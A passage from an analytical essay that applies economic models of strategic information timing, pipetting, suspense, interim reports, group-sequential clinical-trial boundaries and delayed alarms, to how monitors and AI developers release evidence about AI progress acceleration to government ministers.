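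This is the only possible outcome if X starts so low that the receiver wouldn't act yet even if it knew θ was high. The sender can still get the earliest possible action in the high state by revealing θ.

The ability to produce evidence can even make such a sender worse off. A minister with a belief of 60% acts immediately if no more evidence can arrive, but if the minister expects the monitor to reveal the truth shortly, the minister waits and then acts only 60% of the time. A monitor that wants urgent action could therefore cause a delay by announcing that a major report is coming.

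Koh and colleagues explain why timing the release of information helps only a sender who wants delay. The prospect of information can't give a receiver a reason to act early, because a receiver who already has the information can still wait. If the sender is at least as impatient as the receiver, it can do no better than release everything it intends to release at the start. A sender who wants faster action therefore has no reason to hold evidence back, even with full commitment.

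### Which sender a monitor resembles

A developer that wants regulators to hold off is in much the same position as the drug company in the paper's account of recalls. The company profits for as long as its drug stays on sale, while the FDA watches public news about side effects and can withdraw the drug. The company starts with noisy tests that are unlikely to find harm. If enough bad news accumulates, it runs a highly informative test and recalls the drug if the test confirms the problem. So a voluntary recall, or a developer's voluntary withdrawal of a model, can show that the company and the regulator agree by that point, but it doesn't show that the company acted as early as the regulator would have liked.

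A regulator can look for signs of pipetting. Orlov and colleagues suggest treating many inconclusive tests as a warning of possible problems. The timing of the evidence is another sign. A developer that publishes a reassuring but partial study each time a committee schedules a vote is behaving as the model predicts.

Drug companies can make a promise credible by outsourcing trials to contract research organisations. The model predicts that outsourced trials will be more informative than in-house ones but will come significantly later. A developer that brings in an outside monitor may likewise gain both credibility and time. The monitor's independence protects the content of the report, but regulators still need to check whether the due date is later than necessary.

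A monitor that fears a premature response also wants delay, but it may disagree with the minister much less than a developer does. Suppose the monitor assigns a loss of 2 to acting on a false alarm, while the minister assigns a loss of 1. If both think there is a 60% chance that acceleration is sustained, the minister wants to act and the monitor doesn't. If they knew the truth, both would want to act if acceleration is sustained and do nothing otherwise. The monitor therefore has no reason to hold back conclusive evidence. If the evidence is still inconclusive, it can ask the minister to wait and promise the results by a fixed date. The promise is credible because the monitor wants to publish as soon as it knows the truth.

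Withholding conclusive evidence makes sense for this monitor only if it expects the minister to respond wrongly even after learning the truth. In the model, that happens when both know that θ is high but the minister would act at a lower X. The monitor then needs a reason to trust its own view of the costs over the minister's. By the minister's estimate, withholding a known result until month 6 would reduce the value of the minister's best response from 0.6 to 0.32.

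### When interim reports can replace a promise

Suppose again that a developer promises the truth in month 10 and says nothing until then. By month 5, the minister has more reason to wait than at the start, because the truth is only five months away. Waiting is now worth 0.35, while acting is still worth 0.2. The developer could then move the report to month 15, and the minister would keep waiting. A minister who expects this has little reason to believe the original date. Even so, a developer or monitor that can't bind itself may still be able to make a delay credible.

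Koh and colleagues' solution is to release enough information along the way to keep the receiver only just willing to wait. In the example, the developer publishes interim results that sometimes show the acceleration to be temporary, in which case the minister drops the matter. Otherwise, the minister's belief that the acceleration is lasting rises. If that belief reaches 71% by month 5, acting at once and waiting five more months are both worth 0.42, so postponing the full release any further would make the minister act. The belief then has to keep rising, to 84% in month 8, 91% in month 9 and 100% by month 10, when the developer has disclosed all its evidence.

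The interim reports make the minister's alternative to waiting good enough that the developer can't exploit the minister's patience, without changing when or in which cases the minister acts. Koh and colleagues' guarantee that such a plan exists holds only for a finite number of dates, but in continuous time a sender can come as close to it as desired. Koh and Sanguanmoo reach a similar result in *Attention Capture*, where a designer who wants to hold someone's attention also makes beliefs vary along the way.

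Interim reports and pipetting both release evidence in small pieces, but pipetting lowers the receiver's belief each time it doesn't lead to action, whereas these interim reports raise it. After waiting through five updates, a regulator who has become readier to act has some protection against a sixth delay, unlike one who has become a little less worried with each update.

The result doesn't cover the no-commitment version of Orlov and colleagues' model, because X keeps drifting in that version. Public news can make the receiver more or less inclined to act between reports. Whether interim reports can replace a promise about AI therefore depends partly on how much other news arrives during the wait.

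### One disclosure to keep going and one to stop

Some monitors want action to come after a delay, but not the longest possible one. *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026) studies a sender with this kind of preference. The receiver is working on a risky project and must decide when to give it up for a safe alternative. Each month without a breakthrough makes the receiver more pessimistic. The sender privately knows whether a breakthrough would be worth a lot or a little to the receiver.

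For example, a government might be negotiating a voluntary agreement with AI developers, with the option to switch to legislation at any time. A monitor knows how much the agreement would achieve if the developers signed it. The monitor wants the talks to run for about six months, which would give them a fair chance and still leave time to legislate.

Chen and Liu prove that the best plan needs at most two disclosures. If the government would otherwise give up too early, the first disclosure, the accelerator, comes before month 6. If the agreement would achieve little, the monitor reveals this with some probability. A government that doesn't hear this becomes more optimistic and continues. The second disclosure, the brake, comes after month 6. If the agreement would achieve a lot, the monitor confirms this with some probability. A government that doesn't hear this becomes more pessimistic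 and turns to legislation.

The more pessimistic the government is initially, the more the monitor must offer it. As pessimism rises, the monitor first raises the chance that the early disclosure will expose a poor agreement. Once exposure is certain, the monitor can offer more only by disclosing earlier.

Releasing the bad news all at once works best when the sender dislikes uncertainty about the stopping date more than the receiver does. The sender accepts an earlier date on average in exchange for a more predictable one. If the receiver is much more impatient than the sender, releasing some of the bad news gradually can be better.

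Whether the monitor needs to commit depends on what the government would do on its own. If the government would continue past month 6 anyway, the monitor needs only the brake and doesn't have to commit. If the government would stop too early, commitment is necessary. Without it, there is an equilibrium in which the bad news comes out gradually before month 6 and the government never continues past it.

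The interim messages of Koh and colleagues can't solve this problem. They work in settings where information is the receiver's only reason to wait. Chen and Liu's receiver may want to continue even after learning the truth, because the project itself is worthwhile. At any moment, only one belief leaves such a receiver indifferent between stopping and continuing, so the sender can't rearrange its messages. Governments often have other reasons to wait, such as drafting an order or hiring inspectors, so a monitor shouldn't assume that interim reports will replace a promise it can't make.

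### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Orlov and colleagues assume that the receiver knows the sender's costs and can therefore predict when it will disclose. Regulators don't know an AI developer's costs. Suppose the minister expects the developer to reveal the truth in month 6, but the real date is month 14. At month 6 the minister learns of the mistake, but disclosure is now only eight months away. Waiting for it is worth 0.26, more than the 0.2 from acting, so the minister waits again. At the start, the full 14-month wait was worth only 0.14, less than acting immediately. A series of delays can thus leave the minister worse off than any single delay the minister would have accepted.

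A mistake about the response window does more harm. Suppose the minister sees no risk that the window will close and agrees to wait 10 months, but the true risk is 20% a month. The window then has about an 11% chance of still being open after 10 months, so the wait is worth 0.02 instead of 0.21. The minister loses nine-tenths of the value of acting at once. A developer that knows the true risk could gain by not correcting the mistake.

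In the original model, the option to act never expires, because Orlov and colleagues chose an infinite horizon to keep an approaching deadline from affecting behaviour. A constant monthly risk that the window closes can be modelled as heavier discounting, but a final date can't. If the window must close by a certain date, the receiver should refuse any wait longer than the slack, however informative the promised report would be.

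In the formal model, the public state also moves continuously and outside anyone's control. In practice, progress can jump when a company releases an AI model, and the receiver may then pass its own threshold and the sender's disclosure point on the same day. Developers also choose their release dates, so one that wants regulators to wait can postpone a launch, which slows the public news as well as the private evidence.

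Developers also don't have to publish every test. In the model, a sender can choose not to run a test, but it can't conceal what it has found. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) let a sender commit publicly to one experiment, then run more in private and disclose only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many more the sender can run. If that uncertainty is large enough, and the sender could gain from selective disclosure after its best public experiment, it does worse than a sender that can commit to running no others. The second condition fails in the minister's example, because after the vague test the minister either knows the truth or is already waiting. If the minister had more possible responses, such as a reporting duty between doing nothing and a full restriction, a developer could gain from a further favourable result,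 and the minister would have reason to suspect that it had looked for one.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* also shows that this problem doesn't arise for a sender for whom full disclosure is optimal. Regulators' suspicion about hidden tests therefore does less damage to a monitor that wants everything published than to a developer that wants to manage regulators' beliefs.

A sender may know the truth before it runs any public test. Orlov and colleagues argue that their findings can still hold in this case, provided the receiver looks only at the test results and infers nothing from the choice of test. Regulators are unlikely to ignore that choice. If a developer has good internal data but pays for a small, noisy study, the choice suggests that a better study would have produced results less favorable to the developer.

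Pipetting also works only if listening takes the audience no time or effort. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) considers a sender who stops as soon as the receiver is barely willing to approve a project. It shows that if listening takes time or effort and the receiver can decide at any moment, the receiver decides immediately without listening, so persuasion fails. The minister in the pipetting example is in a similar position, because the test adds nothing to the average payoff of 0.2. If reading the developer's study lowered the minister's payoff by even 0.01, acting without reading it would be better.

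## Releasing evidence in steps or in scheduled reports

A monitor that releases evidence in steps needs people to keep reading from one step to the next. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) works out how to release information so that an audience enjoys following it. Its examples include mystery novels, tennis matches, casinos and political primaries.

The audience in their model is Bayesian and enjoys changes in its beliefs. Suspense is the expected variance of the next belief, so it is high when the next piece of news could change the belief a lot, as when a footballer is about to take a free kick. Surprise is the distance between the current belief and the previous one, so a goal from 60 yards creates surprise.

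### A fixed budget of belief changes

Suppose a monitor will have revealed the whole truth about acceleration by the end of the year. A minister's belief starts at p and ends at either 1 or 0. By the averaging rule it ends at 1 with probability p, so the average squared distance between the first belief and the last is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The average squared changes at the separate steps add up to the same total under any release schedule. Squaring the sum of twelve monthly changes gives the square of each change, plus products of changes from different months. Those products average zero, because a Bayesian's expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far. Ely and colleagues call this total a "budget of variance", though they add up the changes for both possible states, which doubles the figure.

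If a minister initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is accelerating, the variance of that belief is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the monitor reveals everything in one report, the change in belief has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If it spreads the variance equally over twelve steps in a year, each change has a variance of 0.0133 and a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. At mid-year, half the variance, 0.08, remains.

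A monitor can also use the budget to check how the audience updates its beliefs. Ely and colleagues note that Augenblick and Rabin used this property to test whether people update as Bayesians. If the monitor asks officials for their probabilities after every report and the squared changes regularly add up to more than the budget, the officials are probably overreacting.

### Suspense and surprise as schedules

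In the model, each extra unit of variance in a period adds less enjoyment than the one before, so the most suspenseful schedule spends the budget in equal steps. With two possible states, only one path does this. At every date the belief takes one of two values, one high and one low, which move apart over time:

½ ± √[(p − ½)² + (t/T) × p(1 − p)]

Here t is the number of steps so far and T is the total. In most periods the belief moves a little further in the direction it was already leaning. Occasionally it jumps to the other value (a plot twist). The table applies the formula to the minister's 20% prior and twelve monthly reports. Its last column assumes, as before, that the minister acts when the belief is above 30%.

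| After month | Low belief | High belief | Chance of a twist that month | Chance the minister is above 30% if acceleration is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 82.1% | 3.3% | 14% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 86.1% | 2.6% | 36% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 91.2% | 2.0% | 62% |
| 9 | 4.2% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 83% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% | 1.4% | 100% |

In about 78% of years there is no twist, and the belief gradually falls from 20% to zero. The suspense comes from what each report might have contained.

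The most surprising schedule is harder to calculate, and Ely and colleagues solve it exactly only for a few steps. With three steps and a 50% prior, the first report moves the belief to 25% or 75%. The second either settles the question or returns the belief to 50%, and the third settles the question if it is still open. The audience may learn the truth early, and uncertainty can rise, which never happens on the suspenseful path. With many steps, the belief moves up and down in small jumps. Ely and colleagues compare this to basketball, where every possession shifts the odds slightly. Football is closer to the suspenseful schedule, since most minutes change the odds little and a goal changes them a lot.

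The surprise schedule needs more commitment from the sender than the suspense schedule. Under the suspense schedule, every possible sequence of updates gives the audience the same total suspense, so the sender has no reason to prefer one. Some sequences under the surprise schedule are dull, and the sender would like to skip them. But if a sports channel replays only matches with comebacks, its viewers soon expect one. A monitor that publishes only its most startling updates would have the same problem, so it has to publish the dull ones too.

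### An audience with nothing to do

The audience in *Suspense and Surprise* has no decision to make and values information only as entertainment. Releasing everything at once is the worst way to reveal the truth to such an audience, because it produces the least suspense and the least surprise.

Releasing everything at once is best for a minister who can respond, provided the monitor already has the evidence and shares the minister's aims. Under the suspenseful schedule, if acceleration is real, there is a 38% chance that the minister's belief is still below the action threshold after six months (last column of the table), although the monitor knew the answer in January. By then, it can easily be too late to respond.

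The model fits the general public better. A single voter can do little with a report on AI acceleration, but many follow political news anyway. Ely and colleagues suggest that suspense and surprise may partly explain this, and that an entertaining political process could leave the electorate better informed. A monitor that relies on public pressure therefore has some reason to care whether its reports, as a series, hold the public's interest.

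A report holds any audience's attention only if it might change someone's mind. The budget limits how often that can happen. It is 0.25 when the audience's belief is at 50% and less than 0.05 when it is at 5%, so interest should fade as a question gets settled, however skilfully the monitor paces its releases. But unlike in a murder mystery, the answer can change, because acceleration can begin after a monitor has correctly reported that there is none. That possibility renews the uncertainty and gives the audience a reason to read the next report.

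The order of the evidence may matter less for attention than editors assume. Ely and colleagues prove that in a two-candidate primary with independent results in each state, the order of the states has no effect on total expected suspense or surprise, even if large swing states go first. If a monitor's findings combine into a verdict in a similar way, it can publish the most urgent ones first without reducing expected suspense or surprise overall.

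A monitor can also create suspense without withholding evidence if it announces when it will take its next measurement. The audience then waits for evidence that doesn't exist yet. But a minister who was about to act may also wait for that evidence.

### What people like to hear, and in what order

Experiments support the definition of suspense better than they support the theory's account of what people choose. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* tested the definition with a card game based on blackjack. The definition explained players' reported suspense well, while most of the simpler rules tested could not match how suspense rose and fell across versions of the game. The paper proposes a way to test whether suspense makes people play for longer, but does not run that test.

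In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) tested whether people prefer to learn an outcome at once or gradually. They asked 125 students to each pick one of three boxes, some of which held a $10 prize. Students could have their own box opened first, which showed immediately whether they had won, or have the other boxes opened first, one minute apart. Nothing they learned could affect their winnings.

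When one box held a prize, the slow option gave gradual good news or decisive bad news. Finding the first box empty raised the chance of winning from a third to a half, and finding the prize there reduced it to zero. Among students with a strict preference, 61% chose this option. When two boxes held prizes, the slow option gave gradual bad news or decisive good news, and only 41% chose it. The two cases are mirror images, so a taste for suspense or surprise predicts the same choice in both. Gul and colleagues explain the difference by the weight people give to the best moment along the way, as many students enjoyed having their hopes raised even if they then lost.

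About a third of the students refused to switch from their preferred option even for 50 cents, or 5% of the prize. Around 16% were indifferent throughout, and 19% always wanted to know as soon as possible. When all the boxes opened together, about 65% of those with a strict preference wanted them opened at the start rather than two minutes later.

Officials who hope that acceleration isn't happening are like the students hoping for a prize. If they have the same preferences, they will favor a series in which each report either confirms acceleration outright or makes it look slightly less likely. That is the pattern of pipetting, the small tests a developer can use to put off regulation. They will be less happy with a series of steadily more worrying reports, although that pattern protects a regulator against repeated postponement. A $10 prize and a one-minute wait are very different from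 a policy decision, but the result is a good reason not to design a release schedule around what readers say they enjoy.

### When delay is costly, leave the evidence alone

Delay doesn't hurt the sender in *Suspense and Surprise*, but in *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026), each week of delay leaves the sender worse off. The sender sees noisy evidence as it continuously arrives and commits to a rule for what the receiver will see. The rule can include staying silent, using vague labels, adding noise and releasing evidence in batches. The sender also decides when to stop. At that point, the receiver takes the action the sender wants if the receiver's belief has reached a threshold.

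The cost of delay is convex if each extra week adds at least as much cost as the one before. When it is convex and two other conditions hold, the sender can do no better than to pass on all the evidence undistorted and choose only when to stop.

The proof begins with the average time needed. Suppose the sender wants to leave the receiver with a particular spread of final beliefs. No policy can produce that spread in less average time than full transparency, which takes

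(2/κ²) × [average Ψ(final belief) − Ψ(prior)]

where Ψ(p) = (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)), and κ measures how clear the evidence is. If acceleration would raise weekly scores by half a standard deviation, κ is 0.5. Take a minister who starts at 20%, and a monitor that stops when the minister's belief reaches either 50% or 5%. The belief reaches 50% one time in three, and the process takes 7.5 weeks on average. No arrangement of summaries and silences gets the same result sooner on average.

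The sender also cares about how much the stopping date varies. When later weeks of delay hurt the sender more than early ones, a process that takes 2 or 13 weeks with equal probability is worse than one that always takes 7.5. Urgun and Whitmeyer use a stopping rule that sets a date in advance for each possible belief and ends the process if the belief takes that value on or after its date. Among transparent rules that lead to the same final beliefs, this one has the least variable stopping date. Withholding or blurring evidence can at best match this rule, and otherwise increases the average delay or the variation.

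The two further conditions are that the sender has no information beyond the evidence so far, and that the receiver never knows more than full transparency would have revealed by the same date. A monitor that stores its raw data and releases them in batches meets the second condition, since each batch only lets the receiver catch up.

A monitor that publishes only a verdict may not meet that condition. In Urgun and Whitmeyer's counterexample, the sender says nothing until a set date, then very quickly reveals only whether the evidence as a whole favours the high state or the low one. The receiver's belief moves towards two-thirds or one-third with equal probability, so if the threshold for action is just below two-thirds, the sender succeeds half the time. Full transparency gets the receiver to the threshold by the set date less than half the time. The verdict does better because it groups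 moderately favourable evidence with strongly favourable evidence. The sender therefore prefers the verdict if delay does no harm until shortly after that date and great harm from then on.

That kind of cost resembles a response window with a known closing date. A monitor that wants action may therefore be tempted to issue a one-line finding just before the window closes. This benefits the monitor but gives the receiver less information than the monitor had. An official who receives such a finding should ask for the numbers behind it.

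The assumption of convex costs doesn't fit every window either. If a window has a constant 4% risk of closing each week, the first week of delay cuts the chance of a timely response by 4 percentage points, but the 26th cuts it by only 1.4. The cost of delay grows more and more slowly, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the window is equally likely to close at any time up to some final date, each week of delay cuts the chance by the same amount, which satisfies the theorem's assumption as long as the monitor is sure to finish before the slack runs out.

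In the main model, the receiver waits until the sender stops. Urgun and Whitmeyer also consider a receiver who can act at any time and loses by waiting. This case needs a stricter condition, under which the sender never releases evidence faster than it arrives, so it cannot release evidence in batches. Any equilibrium that meets this condition has a fully transparent version with the same spread of final beliefs. Both sides are at least as well off in that version because neither waits longer on average.

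In *Persuading while Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about a sender who learns gradually while trying to persuade a receiver to adopt a product. If the sender is impatient enough and their belief follows a random walk, they do best to reveal everything they know in every period until the receiver adopts. Both results fit the earlier finding that controlling the timing of information mainly helps a sender who wants delay.

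### When the evidence itself comes slowly

A monitor may release evidence in steps because evidence takes time to produce. In *Slow persuasion*, Escudé and Sinander (2023) ask how this constraint changes what a sender chooses to find out. Their sender can generate only a little evidence in each period, all of it public. The receiver chooses an action in every period and can change it freely.

In their example, a risky action adds 3 to both sides' payoffs if it is the right one. Either way, taking it subtracts 2 from the receiver's payoff and 1 from the sender's. The receiver therefore acts only if they think the probability that the action is right is at least two-thirds, while the sender would want them to act once it reaches one-third. For AI, the action could be a reversible restriction on automated research, where the sender is a monitor that wants the restriction sooner than the receiver,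 a minister, does.

The sender always produces evidence while the belief is below two-thirds, because the minister isn't acting and the sender's payoff can only rise. At two-thirds the minister starts to act, and stopping there guarantees the sender a payoff of 1 per period. Continuing to certainty would be worth 4/3 on average, but it takes time, and a slight fall in the belief would end the restriction in the meantime. The sender therefore continues until the truth is clear if evidence comes quickly, but stops as soon as the minister is persuaded if it comes slowly.

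When evidence comes slowly, the sender therefore produces less of it overall, and produces it later. The sender could produce the same total over a longer period but chooses not to. Escudé and Sinander prove that this holds for any preferences.

The problem can arise even when a monitor and a government want the same thing. Suppose they agree on how to respond if AI is accelerating and how to respond if it isn't, but the monitor initially puts the probability of acceleration at 50% and the government puts it at 20%. If evidence arrived instantly, this difference wouldn't matter, because full disclosure would bring them to the same view. When evidence arrives slowly enough, the monitor stops short of revealing the full truth. The wider the initial disagreement, the worse the outcome for the monitor.

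A government that relies on a monitor can guard against this by funding a fixed programme of measurements. The monitor then has to keep testing after a restriction comes into force, when it would have most to lose from a reassuring result. Scheduled reports partly ensure this, because a report due in June has to include something about what happened since March.

### What a batch costs

Scheduled reports delay evidence by half the reporting interval on average, if the evidence arrives evenly through the interval. The delay ranges from zero, for evidence that arrives at the end of the interval, to the whole interval, for evidence that arrives at the start. A quarterly report therefore adds an average delay of 6.5 weeks and a maximum of 13.

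The next table adds two measures of the damage from delay. The first is the share of evidence that waits more than 10 weeks, which makes it useless for a response with 10 weeks of slack. The second is how much the delay lowers the chance of responding in time, on average, if the window has a 4% risk of closing each week.

| Report | Average wait | Longest wait | Evidence too late with 10 weeks of slack | Chance lost at 4% a week |
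|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.5 weeks | 1 week | None | 2% |
| Monthly | 2.2 weeks | 4.3 weeks | None | 8% |
| Quarterly | 6.5 weeks | 13 weeks | 23% | 22% |
| Half-yearly | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 62% | 38% |
| Yearly | 26 weeks | 52 weeks | 81% | 59% |

These figures assume that the monitor can publish everything it has on the day of the report. If it stops accepting new evidence three weeks earlier to write and review the text, each piece waits three weeks longer. With quarterly reports, the average wait rises to 9.5 weeks and the maximum to 16.

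Evidence may also arrive unevenly. A developer that knows a report's cut-off date can hand over its records the day after, so that nearly every piece waits the maximum time for release. A monitor that depends on a developer's cooperation should plan around the longest wait.

To choose an interval, a monitor has to weigh this delay against the fixed cost of each report, including the time that officials spend reading it. Let k be the cost of a report, and let h be the cost of delaying one week's evidence by one week. With a report every T weeks, the cost per week is

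k/T + hT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2k/h). A quarterly report is right only if k is about 85 times h. In other words, producing and reading one report must cost as much as delaying a single week's evidence by 85 weeks. If AI progress speeds up and each week of delay becomes twice as costly, the best interval falls from 13 weeks to about 9.

### What a batch buys

A report schedule also reduces the risk of false alarms by limiting how many times the monitor tests its data. Suppose the monitor uses the usual 5% threshold, so it declares that progress has departed from the old trend if data at least this unusual would occur less than 5% of the time under that trend. If the old trend still holds, one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and five tests on the growing data have about a 14% chance of at least one.

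The figure is lower than the roughly 23% that independent tests would give, because each test reuses the earlier data and so the results tend to agree. The rate rises with more tests, to about 32% after fifty. A monitor that tests every week for a year therefore has about a one-in-three chance of announcing a change that never happened, compared with about 13% if it tests quarterly.

Companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a web page and keep checking which one is ahead. In simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-alarm rates above 8% with two checks and above 11% with four.

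*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives an example of a significant early result that did not last, from a simulated trial of a treatment that does nothing. About 40% of the way through, 45 of 143 patients had recovered in one group and 29 of 143 in the other. This difference of 11 percentage points was significant at the 5% level, though it had not been with one patient fewer in each group. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger, so the difference was only 4.5 points and far from significant.

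A monitor can test less often, or keep testing as often and require stronger evidence each time. Statisticians worked out how much stronger the evidence should be for clinical trials, where waiting until the end may mean giving patients the worse treatment for years.

### Boundaries fixed in advance

In a group-sequential trial, the researchers decide beforehand how many times they will look at the data and how strong the result must be at each look. They choose these boundaries to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5%. The table gives three common sets of boundaries for five equally spaced looks. At each look, the p-value (the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the treatment had no effect) must be below the number shown.

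| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

Pocock's boundary requires the same strength of evidence every time. In standard errors, the observed difference has to be at least 2.41. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary starts very high and falls with the square root of the amount of data, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out. For five looks it is

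2.04 × √(5/k)

standard errors at look k, which gives 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. An ordinary single test needs 1.96, so O'Brien and Fleming's rule gives up very little at the end in exchange for the earlier looks. Ciolino and colleagues consider it perhaps the most intuitive of the three, because small early samples are so unstable.

A monitor with a short response window may prefer Pocock's rule. Suppose acceleration is strong enough that the difference would average 4 standard errors by the end of the year. Pocock's rule detects it at the first look 27% of the time, and O'Brien and Fleming's rule 0.3% of the time. By the second look, these rates rise to 57% and 24%. Both rules detect well over 90% of such cases by the end of the year, but by then the warning may be useless. However, Pocock's rule is more likely to miss a milder acceleration altogether, because its last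 test is stricter.

The choice of boundary can change the outcome even on the same data. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under each one. The O'Brien-Fleming version needed 702 patients and would have continued after both interim looks. The Pocock version needed 838 and would have stopped at the second look because the treatment seemed unlikely to prove effective. A monitor should publish its boundary before the first look, because if it chose after seeing the data, it could pick the answer it wanted.

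The dates don't have to be exact. With a later refinement called alpha spending, researchers decide how much of the 5% they can use up by the time they have a given share of the data. The boundary at each look then depends on when the look takes place. This would suit a monitor whose evidence depends on when developers release models or open their records.

### Confidential data and early stopping

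Clinical trials combine these boundaries with strict control over who sees the results. An independent data monitoring committee sees the interim comparisons, but the researchers, patients and public normally don't. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) describes the committee's main job as recommending that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. Under the draft guidance, the committee should keep separate minutes for its open and closed sessions. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the FDA can ask for these records after the trial ends, so outsiders can later check what the committee knew and when.

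A Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes clots from the brains of stroke patients used this system. Ciolino and colleagues report that the investigators planned to enrol 690 patients and look at the results after 25%, 50% and 75% of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. The trial could stop at the first look if the p-value was below 0.0125. At that look, which covered 174 patients, it was 0.004, and the investigators stopped enrolling on the recommendation of the monitoring committee and the trial's steering committee. By then 221 patients had joined. The final analysis of all 221 gave almost the same estimate of the benefit, with stronger evidence.

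Trials can also stop early when more data are unlikely to reveal much. A study of intensive glucose control after a stroke set thresholds for stopping on these grounds at four interim analyses, and ended at the fourth after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About 21% of patients in each group did well. A monitor could use a similar rule to close an inquiry into one suspected acceleration and move its staff to another.

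Committees don't follow the boundaries automatically. Ciolino and colleagues advise treating them as guides, generally not as binding, and considering them alongside everything else known about the trial. This flexibility is useful when the data are odd, but it also makes it easier for a monitor under pressure from a developer or a government to explain away a result that crossed a boundary. A reasonable compromise is to let the monitor depart from its boundary but require it to publish the crossing and its reasons for departing.

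The case for confidentiality is weaker outside medicine. If doctors and patients saw early results, some would switch treatments and the trial might never produce a reliable answer. Publishing a model's benchmark score doesn't undermine the next score in the same way, although a developer might start training for the test. The main danger is that readers will test every new score at the 5% level and announce whatever they find. A monitor can publish scores as they arrive and still reduce that danger by stating in advance which analyses will count and how strong a result has to be.

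Trials also have a planned end, while AI acceleration could begin at any time. A monitor that starts a new five-look plan every January accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, or one every 20 years on average. The weekly CUSUM detector in the earlier example gives one about every two years. The yearly plan's greater caution makes it slower to detect a real acceleration. The 5% error rate is a convention from medical research, and there is no reason specific to AI to think it strikes the right balance between false alarms and late ones. A scheduled test also can't react to what happens between looks, so a monitor that keeps quarterly reports still needs a rule for raising alarms between them.

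## Timing an alarm

An alarm can warn people between scheduled reports, but it also changes what they infer from silence. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) shows how a sender can use that silence to keep a receiver from acting.

### How long silence can reassure

In *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) retell the story of a researcher who works at her desk until she thinks it likely enough that an email has arrived, then stops to check. She can set her computer to beep when one comes. The beep interrupts her, but as long as she hears nothing, she knows no email has arrived and keeps working. The question is which kind of beep keeps her working longest.

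In the AI version, acceleration begins at a hidden date and doesn't stop. If it hasn't begun yet, it begins at a rate of r per month. A minister carries on as usual until the probability that it has begun rises above a threshold p. With no alarm, that probability after t months is 1 − e^(−rt).

Now suppose a developer promises to sound an alarm exactly D months after acceleration begins. If the minister has heard nothing by month t, acceleration can't have begun before month t − D. It can only have begun in the last D months, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−rD). This number stays the same however long the silence lasts. The minister carries on if it is no higher than p, so the longest delay that keeps silence reassuring is

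D = −ln(1 − p)/r

With r = 0.1 per month and p = 0.4, the wait is 0.51/0.1, or 5.1 months. The minister would wait just as long with no alarm.

| Alarm | Average time until the minister acts | What triggers the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 months | Growing worry, which is premature 60% of the time |
| Immediate, but misses half of all cases | 8 months | The alarm 40% of the time, otherwise growing worry |
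| Immediate | 10 months | The alarm, as soon as acceleration begins |
| Delayed by 5.1 months | 15.1 months | The alarm, always 5.1 months late |

The second row uses a formula from Ely's 2016 online appendix for the case where a computer beeps for only some emails. If a monitor misses half of all cases, silence reassures the minister less and less, and after 10.2 months the minister acts without an alarm.

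Ely proves that the delayed alarm is the best policy for a sender who always wants business as usual, but it leaves the minister no better off than having no alarm. Suppose the minister loses 0.4 a month under a restriction and 1 a month under unrestricted acceleration. With no alarm, the minister imposes the restriction after 5.1 months and loses 0.4 a month from then on. With the delayed alarm, the expected loss after that point is also 0.4 a month, because each month before the alarm carries a 40% chance of losing 1 and each month after it is spent under the restriction. With an immediate alarm, the minister would lose nothing until acceleration began.

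The formula also leaves out the response window, because a response in the model works equally well whenever it comes. If a restriction has to be in force within six months of the start of acceleration, a delay of 5.1 months leaves less than four weeks to introduce it. A monitor that shares the minister's aims therefore has no reason to wait the full 5.1 months.

A monitor can use the formula to check whether it is fast enough. In the earlier example, detection, verification, review and publication took 27 weeks, or about 6.2 months. With that lag, there is still a 46% chance that acceleration has already begun when an honest monitor has reported nothing, so a minister with a 40% threshold would act anyway.

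A minister's belief may already be above the threshold when the sender starts. At a belief of 60%, the sender's best policy has a one-in-three chance of revealing immediately that acceleration has begun. Otherwise the belief drops to 40% and the minister carries on. If acceleration can also end, Ely finds that the sender issues false all-clears. When the long-run chance of acceleration is above the threshold, the sender announces every real end and enough false ones to leave the minister's belief at exactly 40% after each announcement, so two in five all-clears are wrong. A minister should therefore ask how a developer decides both that acceleration has begun and that it is over.

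### Why a prompt alert can stop a run

The minister in *Beeps* acts alone. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) is about a crowd in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do, though they can't see one another's choices. Each can "attack" a "regime", such as a bank, a currency or a government's ability to repay its debts. Attacking a bank means withdrawing money. The bank may fail because it is weak, or because enough people withdraw for fear that others will. Basak and Zhou call the second case panic.

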